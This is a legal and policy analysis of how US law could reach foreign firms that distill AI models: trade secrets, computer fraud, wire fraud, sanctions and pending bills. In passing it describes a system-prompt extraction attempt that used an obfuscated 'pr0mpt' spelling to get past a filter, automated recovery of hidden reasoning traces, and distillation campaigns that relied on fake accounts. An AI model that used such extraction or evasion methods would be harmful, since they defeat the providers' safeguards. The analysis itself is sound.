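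Every quote the competitors took from Compulife came from a database that already existed, but in the hypothetical distillation case, the model produced the five million answers only when the developer asked for them. The lab would therefore have to argue that its secret is the model's overall behaviour, and that enough answers reveal it. A court could accept this argument, but that would extend *Compulife* considerably.

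Nobody knew what share of the database the competitors had taken, but the court also inferred that they had taken enough to be a competitive threat, partly because Compulife's revenue fell afterwards while its quotes kept appearing on their site. The same inference would help a lab, which can't say what share of a model's abilities a campaign captured. But if the lab's own sales were growing quickly, it might struggle to show comparable harm.

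The second question is whether the developer used improper means. Federal law counts misrepresentation as improper but allows reverse engineering, working out how a product functions by studying it. The hypothetical case involves something like both, since the reseller lied to get the accounts and the developer then studied the model's output. The official commentary on the model state law behind these definitions says reverse engineering is lawful only if the person acquired the product fairly, for example by buying it on the open market. The false names would therefore probably defeat a defence of reverse engineering.

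*Learning or Extraction?* (Tiwari, 2026) is more doubtful that the *Compulife* ruling would reach distillers. The competitors in that case went beyond the permission that a public website implies and copied the arrangement of Compulife's code to make their program work. A distiller with a paid account has express permission to send queries. This is a good argument for a customer who registers honestly, but a weaker one for a customer who got permission by registering under invented identities.

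A lab has a better claim to secrecy for text it deliberately withholds. OpenEvidence, an American company with an AI search tool for medical professionals, sued its Canadian competitor Pathway Medical in February 2025. It accused Pathway of trying to extract the tool's system prompt, the hidden instructions for how a model should behave. Bloomberg Law reported that Pathway allegedly got in with a practitioner's medical credentials. In one input quoted in the complaint, the user asked about an antibiotic and then told the system to give its "pr0mpt", a spelling presumably meant to get past a filter.

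Pathway replied that questioning a model through a public interface was lawful reverse engineering, according to JD Supra. Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) also argued that OpenEvidence had not identified a trade secret. No judge decided the question. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) explains that OpenEvidence withdrew the suit in October 2025 because Doximity, another competitor it was suing, had bought Pathway. OpenEvidence also dropped the trade-secret claims from its suit against Doximity, according to the law firm Steptoe. Chambers' legal guide *Trade Secrets 2026* says courts could treat such questioning as either a breach of duty or something like reverse engineering.

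A hidden reasoning trace is the closest equivalent to a system prompt in a distillation campaign. The developer could argue, if it had tricked the model into writing out its traces, that the lab had protected them badly. It might cite OpenAI's own test, in which automated attackers often recovered GPT-6 Astra's hidden reasoning. But trade-secret law requires only reasonable precautions, even if someone finds a way around them, as the Eleventh Circuit repeated in *Compulife*. A lab would therefore have a fairly good trade-secret claim over extracted traces and a poor one over ordinary answers.

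### Computer fraud

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A Georgia police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database for money. The court held that he hadn't violated the Act, because he had permission to use the database, though not for that purpose. It asked whether the "gates" to that part of the system were up or down for him, meaning whether he was entitled to access it, regardless of his reason.

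A customer who signs up honestly and then trains a competing model on the answers is in much the same position as the sergeant, because the lab gave him access and he used what he got for a forbidden purpose. Tiwari reaches the same conclusion about a distiller with a valid API key and a paid subscription.

The developer in the hypothetical case had no such permission, because the lab refuses to serve it. The developer might cite *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, in which a data company collected LinkedIn profiles against LinkedIn's wishes. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled in 2022 that the Act probably doesn't prohibit collecting pages that anyone can see without logging in. That ruling is little help to the developer, because a lab's API requires an account.

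It is harder to say whether lying on a registration form counts as getting around a gate, and a court could go either way on the first accounts the reseller opened. The developer could argue that the lab opened the gate itself when it issued the accounts. In *Van Buren*, the justices worried about making criminals of people who break website rules, for example by using a pseudonym on Facebook. They left open whether a limit written only in a contract or policy can close a gate.

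A lab has a stronger legal claim once it has told the developer to stay out. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company kept collecting data from Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter, and got around the site's attempt to block it. The Ninth Circuit held that this violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A letter costs little, so a lab that has identified a developer could send one and have a much stronger claim over any accounts the developer uses afterwards.

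Stolen API keys, which some campaigns allegedly used, would make the case easier still. Someone who uses a stolen key can't claim to have the lab's permission, because the lab gave that permission to the key's owner.

Judge Richard Stearns refused to dismiss OpenEvidence's claims against Doximity for computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment, Bloomberg Law reports. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law if it happened. Still, the ruling suggests that a computer-fraud claim doesn't fail just because the defendant typed questions into the company's product.

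A lab that won its lawsuit might recover little money. To sue, it usually has to show a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The cost of investigating the intrusion counts towards that loss, but the competitive value of the copied answers generally doesn't. A court could also order the developer to stop, but the order would help only if the developer obeyed it.

Just Security argues that computer fraud may fit more directly than trade-secret theft because the copiers used fraudulent credentials. That seems right for stolen keys and for accounts opened after a warning, but it is less clear for a reseller that lied on the sign-up form and paid its bills.

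### Wire fraud

Deception is central to wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Prosecutors don't have to show that the answers were secret or that anyone broke into a computer, but they must show that the developer was trying to obtain money or property. Two recent Supreme Court decisions affect how they could show that.

In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), a contractor had helped rig the bidding for a development project in Buffalo, New York. Prosecutors argued that he had deprived the victim of information it needed to decide how to use its assets. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a right to such information is not property. Prosecutors would therefore have difficulty if they argued only that the reseller's lies prevented the lab from choosing its customers.

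*Kousisis v. United States* (2025) helps prosecutors more. A contractor won painting jobs in Philadelphia by falsely promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. It did the painting and argued that the state had lost nothing because the state got the work it paid for. The Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions, ruling that prosecutors need not show that a defendant meant to cause an economic loss if he used a material lie to obtain money or property. The developer therefore couldn't defend itself just by arguing that it paid the lab's normal prices.

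But the defendant in *Kousisis* lied to get money, whereas the liar in the hypothetical case paid money and received answers. Prosecutors would have to persuade the court that the answers, or the computing time used to produce them, were the lab's property. They have a good argument, since the lab sells both by the token. It may be easier to show that hidden reasoning is property, because the Supreme Court held in 1987 that a company's confidential business information is property.

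An older case, *United States v. Bruchhausen* (1992), supports the opposite conclusion. The defendant bought American equipment by promising that it would stay in the country, then shipped it to the Soviet bloc. The Ninth Circuit reversed his wire fraud convictions. The manufacturers had received the full price, and the court held that their interest in where the equipment ended up was not property. *Kousisis* undermines the point about the price, and the equipment itself was plainly property. Even so, a developer on trial in California would surely cite *Bruchhausen*, because an AI lab's wish to keep its answers out of China resembles the manufacturers' interest in where their equipment ended up.

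The lies also have to be material, meaning they would matter to a lab's decision to sell. The false locations probably meet that test because labs publish lists of the countries they serve. An invented name alone might not, if the lab would have sold the same answers to the real person. A lab's testimony that the lies mattered would be unconvincing if it had knowingly tolerated resellers for years.

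The reseller told the lies, so prosecutors would also need evidence that the developer knew about them and took part in the scheme. Messages between the two might show this, but investigators would have to obtain them from Singapore or China. If they could, wire fraud would probably be the best criminal charge in the hypothetical case.

### Contract and copyright

Tiwari calls contract "today's most direct tool." The lab has a good claim against the reseller, which accepted the lab's terms and broke them. The developer may never have accepted the terms, and a contract generally binds only its parties. The lab could instead accuse the developer of inducing the reseller to break its contract. It would have to prove that the developer knew about the terms, which shouldn't be difficult when the lab publishes them and the developer needed a reseller to avoid them. The lab would have a more direct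 claim if the developer's own employees had opened the accounts, as StepFun's allegedly did.

Calculating the damages is harder. The lab received its fees, so its loss is mainly the customers who later chose the developer's model. If the developer took $20 million of business from the lab, the lab would have to show how much of that resulted from the copied answers and how much from the developer's own work. Nobody has managed to measure that split for any of the accused Chinese firms.

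A contract claim can still succeed where a computer-fraud claim fails. After hiQ's success in the Ninth Circuit, the trial judge found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, including through contractors who used fake profiles, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000. OpenEvidence also relied on contract, along with claims of false advertising and unfair competition, when it accused Veracity Health of using over 600 carefully written questions to copy OpenEvidence's model, according to Steptoe. The companies settled within months, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

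A lab that won in court could still struggle to collect money from a Chinese company. The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's civil judgments, although Chinese courts have recognised a few American ones. The lab's chances would be better if the developer had assets or customers in the United States.

Copyright law fits even less well because the lab probably owns no copyright in the outputs. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit held that a copyrighted work needs a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, as Tiwari notes. A user who writes or substantially edits part of a text may own that part, but that doesn't give the lab a claim. OpenAI and Anthropic also give their customers whatever rights the companies have in the outputs, and the customer in the hypothetical case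 was the reseller.

Copyright law could even weaken the lab's other claims, because it overrides, or pre-empts, some state-law claims over the copying of text. In *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, a publisher claimed that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself by training on its articles. The judge held that federal copyright law pre-empts such claims, according to Sookman (2025). A distiller could make the same argument if OpenAI sued it for unjust enrichment, though it is unclear how the rule applies to text without a human author. Judge Stearns let OpenEvidence's unjust-enrichment claim proceed, so the argument doesn't always succeed.

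Patents don't depend on secrecy, and Steptoe suggests they may suit features that anyone can observe. But a federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that applying ordinary machine-learning steps to a new field is an abstract idea that nobody can patent. A lab would need a patent on a specific technical improvement and proof that the student model used it.

### Export controls

US export rules cover information as well as goods, and sending a file abroad can count as an export. The rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Most AI model answers about programming or mathematics don't contain technology that requires a licence to export to China. An answer explaining how to make a restricted chipmaking tool might, whether a model or an engineer wrote it.

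In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most powerful closed models to the list of controlled technology. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. Even if enforced, the rule would not reach copying through an interface, because the developer doing the copying receives the model's answers, not its weights. The November 2026 restrictions don't reach it either, because they concern access to computing power.

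Z.AI may be a special case. The Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in January 2025, under the name Zhipu, according to Just Security. A listed company can need a licence to receive even ordinary American software that others in China could receive without one. The department could argue that this requirement covers a program Claude wrote in the United States and sent to Z.AI. Nobody seems to have tested this in court, and the labs may not want anyone to try, because the lab would be the exporter and the government can impose civil penalties even on exporters who didn't know they were breaking the rules.

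Prosecutors have instead used export law against hardware diversion. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced charges over high-performance servers allegedly diverted to China. The case concerns hardware, so it would be of little help in a prosecution over model outputs.

### Conduct outside the United States

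Congress explicitly extended the trade-secret laws to some conduct abroad. Section 1837 of the criminal code covers American citizens, permanent residents and companies. It also covers foreigners if anyone committed "an act in furtherance of the offense" in the United States.

Motorola used this provision against Hytera, a Chinese radio maker. Hytera had hired engineers from Motorola's Malaysian office, who brought thousands of confidential files with them. In 2024 the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit held that section 1837 applies to civil suits as well as prosecutions. It held that Hytera met the section's requirement of an act in the United States by promoting the resulting radios at American trade shows. Motorola could therefore recover profits from worldwide sales, and the court upheld about $136 million in compensation and $272 million in punitive damages under the trade-secret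 law. It did not allow copyright damages for the foreign sales, because Motorola hadn't shown that any of the copying took place in the United States.

By that reasoning, the developer in the hypothetical case could face a claim over its worldwide sales if it marketed its model to Americans. But the lab would first have to prove that it had a trade secret. There was never serious doubt that Motorola's source code was one.

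Prosecutors may not need a special provision to charge a foreign developer with computer fraud or wire fraud. If the lab's servers are in California, the developer accesses a computer in the United States and sends its messages over American networks. In *United States v. Hussain* (2020), the Ninth Circuit upheld wire fraud convictions because the defendant had used wires in the United States, even though much of the fraud took place abroad. A prosecution would be less straightforward if a cloud company had answered the developer's requests from a data centre in Singapore, although the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does cover foreign computers whose use affects American commerce.

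A Chinese company may not come to court even if a US law covers it. Just Security warns that indictments of people in China would be hard to enforce under any statute. Hytera did defend itself, and in January 2025 it pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal Motorola's trade secrets. Hytera had American business to protect, as does Alibaba, whose stock is listed in New York. A small developer with no American assets would have less reason to appear.

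### The charge of double standards

Many people found it hard to sympathise with Anthropic when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026. Five months earlier, it had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, 2026). Elon Musk, who owns a competing lab, called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale", according to Just Security. In July, Beijing accused American companies of training models on Chinese examples (Deccan Chronicle, *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples*, 2026).

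Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate technique but objects to the false accounts and the evasion of its regional ban. Just Security says that authors can sue American labs in American courts, while Chinese labs are much harder to reach. It also argues that the government has an interest in keeping these capabilities from China's military, regardless of how the American labs behaved. That interest may justify government action, but it doesn't answer the charge that the American labs are being unfair.

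A better answer is to distinguish between how material is used and how it is obtained, but that distinction also counts against Anthropic. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), the authors' case, the judge ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. He did not extend that protection to Anthropic's permanent library of pirated copies. Anyone who applies the distinction consistently would object to both the pirated books and the false accounts.

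The objection is strongest against a copyright claim. If a lab did own its outputs, a distiller could use the labs' own argument that training on other people's work is fair use. The lab might reply that the distiller was building a direct competitor. A federal court in Delaware accepted a similar point in February 2025, when it ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal material to build a competing research tool. But a lab that relied on this ruling would help the publishers and authors who say that AI models compete with their work.

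Contract claims are awkward for the labs too. Reddit has sued Anthropic for collecting users' posts in breach of the site's rules, and it is hard for Anthropic to argue that such rules don't matter when it wants to enforce its own. A judge may also refuse an injunction to a plaintiff who has behaved badly, under the doctrine of "unclean hands". The doctrine usually requires misconduct closely connected to the dispute, and downloading pirated novels has little connection to a Chinese developer's use of false accounts.

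The objection barely weakens a fraud charge. A lab's past conduct isn't a defence to wire fraud or to the use of stolen API keys, although it might make a jury less sympathetic to the lab. That conduct would matter more if the lab had itself used invented identities to collect training data.

### No lawsuit or prosecution so far

As of 4 December 2026, no American AI lab appears to have sued a foreign firm over distillation. US prosecutors don't appear to have publicly charged one either, though a sealed indictment could exist. OpenEvidence brought a similar suit against Pathway, a Canadian company, accusing it of extracting information through prompts. But the alleged target was the system prompt, and OpenEvidence is not a frontier lab.

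Lawyers who advise AI companies think the labs could sue Chinese competitors for breach of contract, according to Hindustan Times. But they say conclusive evidence would be hard to gather when the copier used foreign middlemen, and a long court battle offers little benefit in such a fast-moving industry. A lawsuit could also force a lab to reveal how it detects copying, which it has tried to keep secret, and the defendant could countersue. Doximity's counterclaims against OpenEvidence, which include false advertising and defamation, are also proceeding.

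Blocking distillation may slow foreign firms sooner than a lawsuit could. Z.AI planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but missed the date, partly because the labs' safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

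## Sanctions, trade blacklists and proposed legislation

The US government can penalise a foreign company without suing it or charging it with a crime. Officials put the company on a list, and others must then stop selling to it, paying it or working for it. No jury hears the evidence first, and officials can rely on classified material that the company never sees. Four such tools could apply to a Chinese AI developer.

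| Tool | Who decides | What officials must find | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | A committee led by the Commerce Department | Reasonable cause to believe that the firm is involved, or risks becoming involved, in activities against US security or foreign policy interests | Suppliers need a licence, usually refused, to send it US-controlled goods, software or technology |
| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act | The President, acting through his departments | The firm knowingly took part in, or benefited from, a significant theft of American trade secrets that threatens the country | At least five of twelve listed sanctions |
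| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The President, usually acting through the Treasury | The firm meets the conditions of an order based on a declared national emergency | Usually blocking sanctions, which freeze its US assets and bar Americans from dealing with it |
| Pentagon list of Chinese military companies | The Defense Department | The firm has ties to China's military or contributes to its defence industry, and operates in the United States | The Pentagon may not buy from it |

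None of these tests requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and only the second requires a trade secret.

### The Entity List and the November listings

The committee that decides which companies go on the Entity List has members from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, according to Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security. It can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so a single department can keep a company on the list when all the others want it removed. The committee needs "specific and articulable facts" that show a significant risk, but it doesn't have to find that the company broke a law.

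A listing places the legal duty on suppliers. An exporter can apply for a licence to sell to a listed company, but the Bureau of Industry and Security generally starts from a presumption of refusal.

A listed company can ask the committee to reconsider. In November 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) removed one Chinese entity after reviewing additional information. Going to court is harder because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the law people normally use to challenge federal agencies. The company can still claim that the government violated the Constitution, but a foreign company with no presence in the United States has few constitutional rights.

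The committee can list firms on the basis of risk, as it did on 23 November 2026. It added Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary Apex, the cloud company Megaspeed International, and five other firms: Swiftdata in Singapore, Megaspeed (Thailand), and MSFusion, Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International, which are listed under Malaysia. It said there was a significant risk that the seven were, or could become, involved in diverting advanced computing products to unauthorised users. According to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, the rule did not cite a specific violation by Apex.

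According to The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*, Alibaba replied that Apex "has never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions" and promised to use "all legal avenues". Before the listing, Megaspeed had said it took US export rules seriously and had hired an American law firm to check its compliance. MSFusion had denied that Megaspeed held any stake in it.

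Officials did not cite copying as a reason for the Apex listing. They may also have had the distillation accusations against Alibaba in mind, but their stated reasons don't support counting the listing as a penalty for distillation.

The listing affects the seven firms differently. Apex is a subsidiary of a company headquartered in China, so under rules from 2023 it already needed a licence to buy the most advanced chips in Singapore. The listing extends that requirement to ordinary American hardware and software. The listing probably hurts Megaspeed more, because a cloud company needs a steady supply of chips, servers and spare parts to stay in business.

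Alibaba itself is not on the Entity List. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the list's restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed firms. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) soon suspended that rule until 9 November 2026 as part of a truce with Beijing, with an option to extend the suspension. Even in force, the rule would not apply Apex's restrictions to Alibaba, because it covers a listed company's subsidiaries and not its parent.

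For a developer such as DeepSeek, a listing would add little to the chip restrictions that already apply to every company in China. It would extend the restrictions to everyday American technology and bar the developer from getting any chips that Washington licensed for the Chinese market, as it did with Nvidia's H20 in 2025. In its March 2026 memo *AI Distillation Attacks*, IAPS also sees value in a listing as a warning to cloud providers, chip distributors and equipment vendors that dealing with the firm carries regulatory risk.

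Z.AI had been on the Commerce Department's trade blacklist for well over a year when, according to Anthropic, it copied Claude in mid-2026. If Anthropic is right, the listing did not prevent the copying. But the department hadn't listed Z.AI for copying, so the company had no reason to think stopping would get it off the list.

### Sanctions for stolen trade secrets

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act became law on 5 January 2023, and the government first used it more than three years later. On 24 February 2026 the State Department sanctioned the Russian Sergey Zelenyuk, his company Operation Zero and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates over trade secrets stolen from an American company, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

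Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions* points out that the law is meant for overseas thieves and those who benefit from their thefts, whom American courts can't easily reach. The State, Justice and Treasury departments coordinated their February actions, which Steptoe's *The Trump Administration Targets Trade Secret Theft* took as a sign of a broader approach to enforcement.

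The sanctions of 19 October 2026 applied the law to AI. The State Department found that Linwei Ding's start-up Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" a significant theft of trade secrets on or after 5 January 2023, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The law doesn't cover earlier thefts, but Ding kept copying Google's files until April 2023, so it covers some of his uploads.

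"Benefitted" fits Zhisuan better than the department's other alternative, because the company was founded in 2023, by which time Ding had done most or all of the copying that prosecutors charged. A start-up can benefit from stolen files without using the designs in them, for example by persuading investors that it can build what Google built. According to the State Department, Ding advertised his knowledge of Google's technology when he applied to MiraclePlus's start-up programme.

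His acquittal on the espionage charges did not bar the sanctions, because the sanctions law doesn't require a link to a foreign government. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, the Associated Press reports.

Sanctions can do little to Zhisuan, which Ding's lawyers had described as defunct, but MiraclePlus has much more to lose. Lu Qi, a former Microsoft executive, founded it to continue the Chinese programme of Y Combinator, the Silicon Valley start-up investor. It has since backed the AI company SiliconFlow and the robot maker AgiBot, which are both considering Hong Kong listings, The Straits Times reports. The department also sanctioned three MiraclePlus affiliates.

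The State Department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed capital in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies that it invested and says nobody contacted it before the announcement. It is in talks to have the sanctions lifted and expects to settle through "candid communication". The law also covers anyone who significantly supports a trade-secret theft, financially or otherwise, and the department may have relied on that part. But funding a start-up isn't obviously supporting a theft, and the investment agreement that prosecutors described dates from November 2023, seven months after the last copying for which they charged Ding.

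The effect on MiraclePlus depends on which sanctions the government chose. The law lists twelve and requires at least five. The most severe freezes all of a company's property in the United States. Others put the company on the Entity List, stop American banks from lending it more than $10 million in a year, bar Americans from investing in its shares or debt, or keep its executives out of the country. The Straits Times reported only that the measures "may include" frozen assets and banking restrictions.

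A sanctioned company can ask the government to take it off the sanctions list, or it can sue. Judges generally defer to the government on sanctions, asking only whether it followed the law and had a reasonable basis for its decision. MiraclePlus could probably help its case more by producing bank records that show no payment to Zhisuan than by arguing about what the law means.

China's commerce ministry expressed "firm opposition" to the sanctions and promised "necessary measures" without specifying any. It also said that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

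In the same March memo, IAPS recommended that the government consider using this law against DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and their principals. The government would face the same difficulty as a lab in court, because it is doubtful that a model's ordinary answers are trade secrets. But it could sanction a developer before any court had tested the theory, and a judge would consider it only if the developer sued. The law is therefore a quick way to punish copying, but a risky one, because a defeat in court would weaken later cases against firms that had stolen actual files.

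### Alibaba and the Pentagon's list

The Pentagon's list, known as the 1260H list after a section of a defence law, contains 188 companies. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD on 8 June 2026. Anthropic's letter accusing Alibaba of copying Claude is dated two days later, so the listing wasn't based on it. Alibaba denies any military ties and says its products serve retail, logistics and business customers.

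A place on the list restricts the Pentagon's contracts with the company and, from 2027, its purchases of the company's products through third parties, as The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist* explains. It is not a formal sanction, and it costs Alibaba little directly because the company does little business with the US military.

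A separate lobbying rule hurt Alibaba sooner. From 30 June, the Pentagon could not do business with any company whose lobbyists also worked for a listed firm. Lobbyists had to choose between Alibaba and American defence contractors, and all of Alibaba's registered lobbyists, more than two dozen people, withdrew. Alibaba argued that the rule violated its freedom of speech by taking away "its voice" with the federal government, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to US blacklist*.

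Judge Eumi Lee temporarily suspended the lobbying rule for Alibaba in July, after the Pentagon agreed to a pause. On 26 October a preliminary injunction replaced that arrangement and ordered the government to stop enforcing the rule against companies that share lobbyists with Alibaba. Alibaba can therefore hire lobbyists in Washington again, including to argue against the bills on distillation. But the judge did not rule on Alibaba's listing (The Business Times, *Alibaba wins ruling on lobbying ban tied to US blacklisting*), and the company is still on the list.

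That part of the case will be harder. The drone maker DJI sued over its own listing and lost in 2025. The judge rejected most of the Pentagon's reasons but upheld the listing on one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge rules that drone maker DJI is affiliated with China’s defense industry*. The same judge had already ruled against Hesai, which makes laser sensors for vehicles. But the phone maker Xiaomi won an injunction in 2021 against its listing under an earlier law, and the Pentagon then dropped the listing. The DJI ruling suggests that Alibaba would have to defeat every reason the Pentagon offers that could justify the listing on its own.

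### The bills against distillation

A House committee report of April 2026 argued that existing penalties were too weak because exporters and middlemen treated serious violations as "a tolerable cost of doing business". It recommended legislation to raise civil and criminal penalties. The report also described software that reroutes requests to American models, and found that other programmers had copied or modified two such public projects about 11,000 times. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* credits the report to the Foreign Affairs Committee, while other coverage names the Select Committee on China.

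The main bill is H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which Republicans Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced on 15 April. It would have the executive branch identify the copiers, publish their names and decide whether to use existing tools against them, but it would not create a new crime.

The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation "to replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". The copier must also do at least one of three things:

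- get around technical, contractual or geographic restrictions on access
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
- break terms of use that specifically prohibit training another model on the outputs

Officials could infer the purpose from the number and pattern of the queries, their focus on particular abilities, coordination between accounts, or timing that matches another model's development schedule. Anthropic used much the same clues to attribute the campaigns it reported in February. The bill sets no minimum number of exchanges.

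Any one of the three is enough, so a developer could carry out an "attack" by breaking a lab's terms, without lying to anyone. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, objects that these terms are private contracts, which differ between companies and often change. She would require both deliberate account fraud and a systematic effort to extract capabilities. The bill as introduced would cover a foreign graduate student who opens one account in his own name and trains a small model on the answers. Her version would exclude him but still cover the campaigns that Anthropic describes.

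The bill applies to any "entity of concern", which includes any foreign person who carries out a model extraction attack, even in Canada or France. Americans who do the same thing don't become entities of concern, so the bill doesn't affect American teams that train on the outputs of Claude or GPT.

The bill would first require an assessment, due 180 days after enactment, of which foreign entities had carried out such attacks and which were supplying the attackers with false accounts. The State Department would then publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" on its website. The assessment would include proxy resellers, but the public list would cover only those who "conducted or directed" attacks. The bill would also exempt services that only disguise a user's location so that people in countries such as China can reach the open internet.

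The Entity List committee would then have to vote on whether to add the attackers, and the President could block their property under his emergency powers. But the bill as introduced requires that vote only for attackers identified after the first assessment is complete. The first assessment would cover the campaigns of 2025 and 2026, so DeepSeek and the others could avoid the required vote unless they kept copying. This may be a drafting mistake. The congressional committee later amended the bill, and officials can list those firms under existing rules even without it.

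The bill's only fines and prison terms are for people who violate a blocking order, typically by doing business with a sanctioned developer. The maximum civil fine would be at least $250,000, or twice the value of the transaction if that is greater, and those who acted wilfully could face up to 20 years in prison. A copier who never dealt in blocked property would face neither, so the bill falls short of the higher penalties that the April report recommended.

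Just Security defends the choice to let the President impose sanctions without requiring him to. He could delay them or offer to withhold them if a developer stopped copying, which would give the developer a reason to stop. The public list and yearly reports would let Congress see which developers he had not sanctioned. But he could also trade the sanctions away for something unrelated to AI.

Publicly naming companies has risks when the evidence comes mainly from the companies that want the penalties. Maldonado wants a public summary of the evidence for each name on the list, even where the sources stay secret. This would be useful because outsiders still can't check any of the labs' counts. It would also help a company accused by mistake, which can hardly rebut evidence it has never seen.

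The Lobby News' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 0. Just Security expected that Congress might attach it to the annual defence bill. The House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* lists several technology provisions, none of them about distillation. The Senate's defence bill had stalled a week earlier, when its supporters fell short of the 60 votes needed to begin debate.

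H.R. 8283 has a companion in S. 5252, the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), or BLADE Act. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced it on 5 August. It would also expose foreign distillers publicly and authorise export controls and financial sanctions against them, according to the Office of Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026). The bill went to the Banking Committee. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, sponsors the bill, so it has a better chance of a hearing than most.

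Other proposals focus on defence rather than punishment. A bill that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced in July would help AI companies work together against espionage and distillation (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, 2026). In October, House members from both parties proposed that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, write guidance on distillation (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). These bills wouldn't require proof of which company was behind a campaign, and they could help even if sanctions fail. The Center for Data Innovation warns that sanctions may do little to stop copying that Beijing approves of if developers come to see them as another business cost.

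### What a listing would mean for Americans who use the models

Many American companies run Chinese open-weight models on their own computers. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba have all released such models, so penalties against these firms could also affect the models' American users. The effect would depend heavily on which penalty the government chose.

| What an American does | Developer on the Entity List | Developer under blocking sanctions |
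|---|---|---|
| Runs weights downloaded earlier | Allowed | Probably allowed, but unsettled |
| Downloads a new model from the developer | Allowed | Unsettled |
| Pays to use the developer's own API | Usually allowed | Forbidden |
| Sells the developer US software or hardware | Needs a licence | Forbidden |

The Entity List restricts what Americans send to a listed company, so if DeepSeek were listed, a Texas start-up that had built its product on DeepSeek's weights could keep using them. It would need to be careful about sending DeepSeek unpublished technical information, for example when asking for help with a fault. Just Security points out that the heavier burden would fall on American cloud providers and model platforms, which would have to screen customers for links to a listed developer.

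Blocking sanctions would interfere with payments, hosting and licensing. According to Just Security, they would also raise hard questions for American firms whose products contain Chinese open-weight models. One is whether the developer still has a legal interest in a copy of the model on someone else's server. The developer may own the copyright and license the weights to users, and the Treasury interprets "interest" in property very broadly. Sanctions also usually forbid Americans to accept goods or services from a blocked company, which might include a free download.

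The users would have a good argument, because the emergency powers law doesn't let the President restrict the exchange of "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's measures against TikTok. A published file of weights looks more like information than a bank account does, but it is also software used commercially, and no court appears to have decided whether the exemption covers it.

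The Treasury faced a similar problem in 2022, when it sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service built on open-source code that hides the origin of cryptocurrency. The Treasury told Americans that they could still copy the code, publish it and teach from it. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the Treasury couldn't block the parts of the program that nobody owned or controlled. That ruling might not protect people who use AI models, because model developers claim rights in their weights. But the Treasury could give those users, in advance, the same assurance it gave about Tornado Cash's code.

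Just Security recommends that the government prepare such exceptions, called general licences, and periods for companies to wind down their dealings. Without them, a cautious American company would probably remove a sanctioned model from its products before any court had ruled, because a mistake could lead to a large fine and the company could usually use another model instead.

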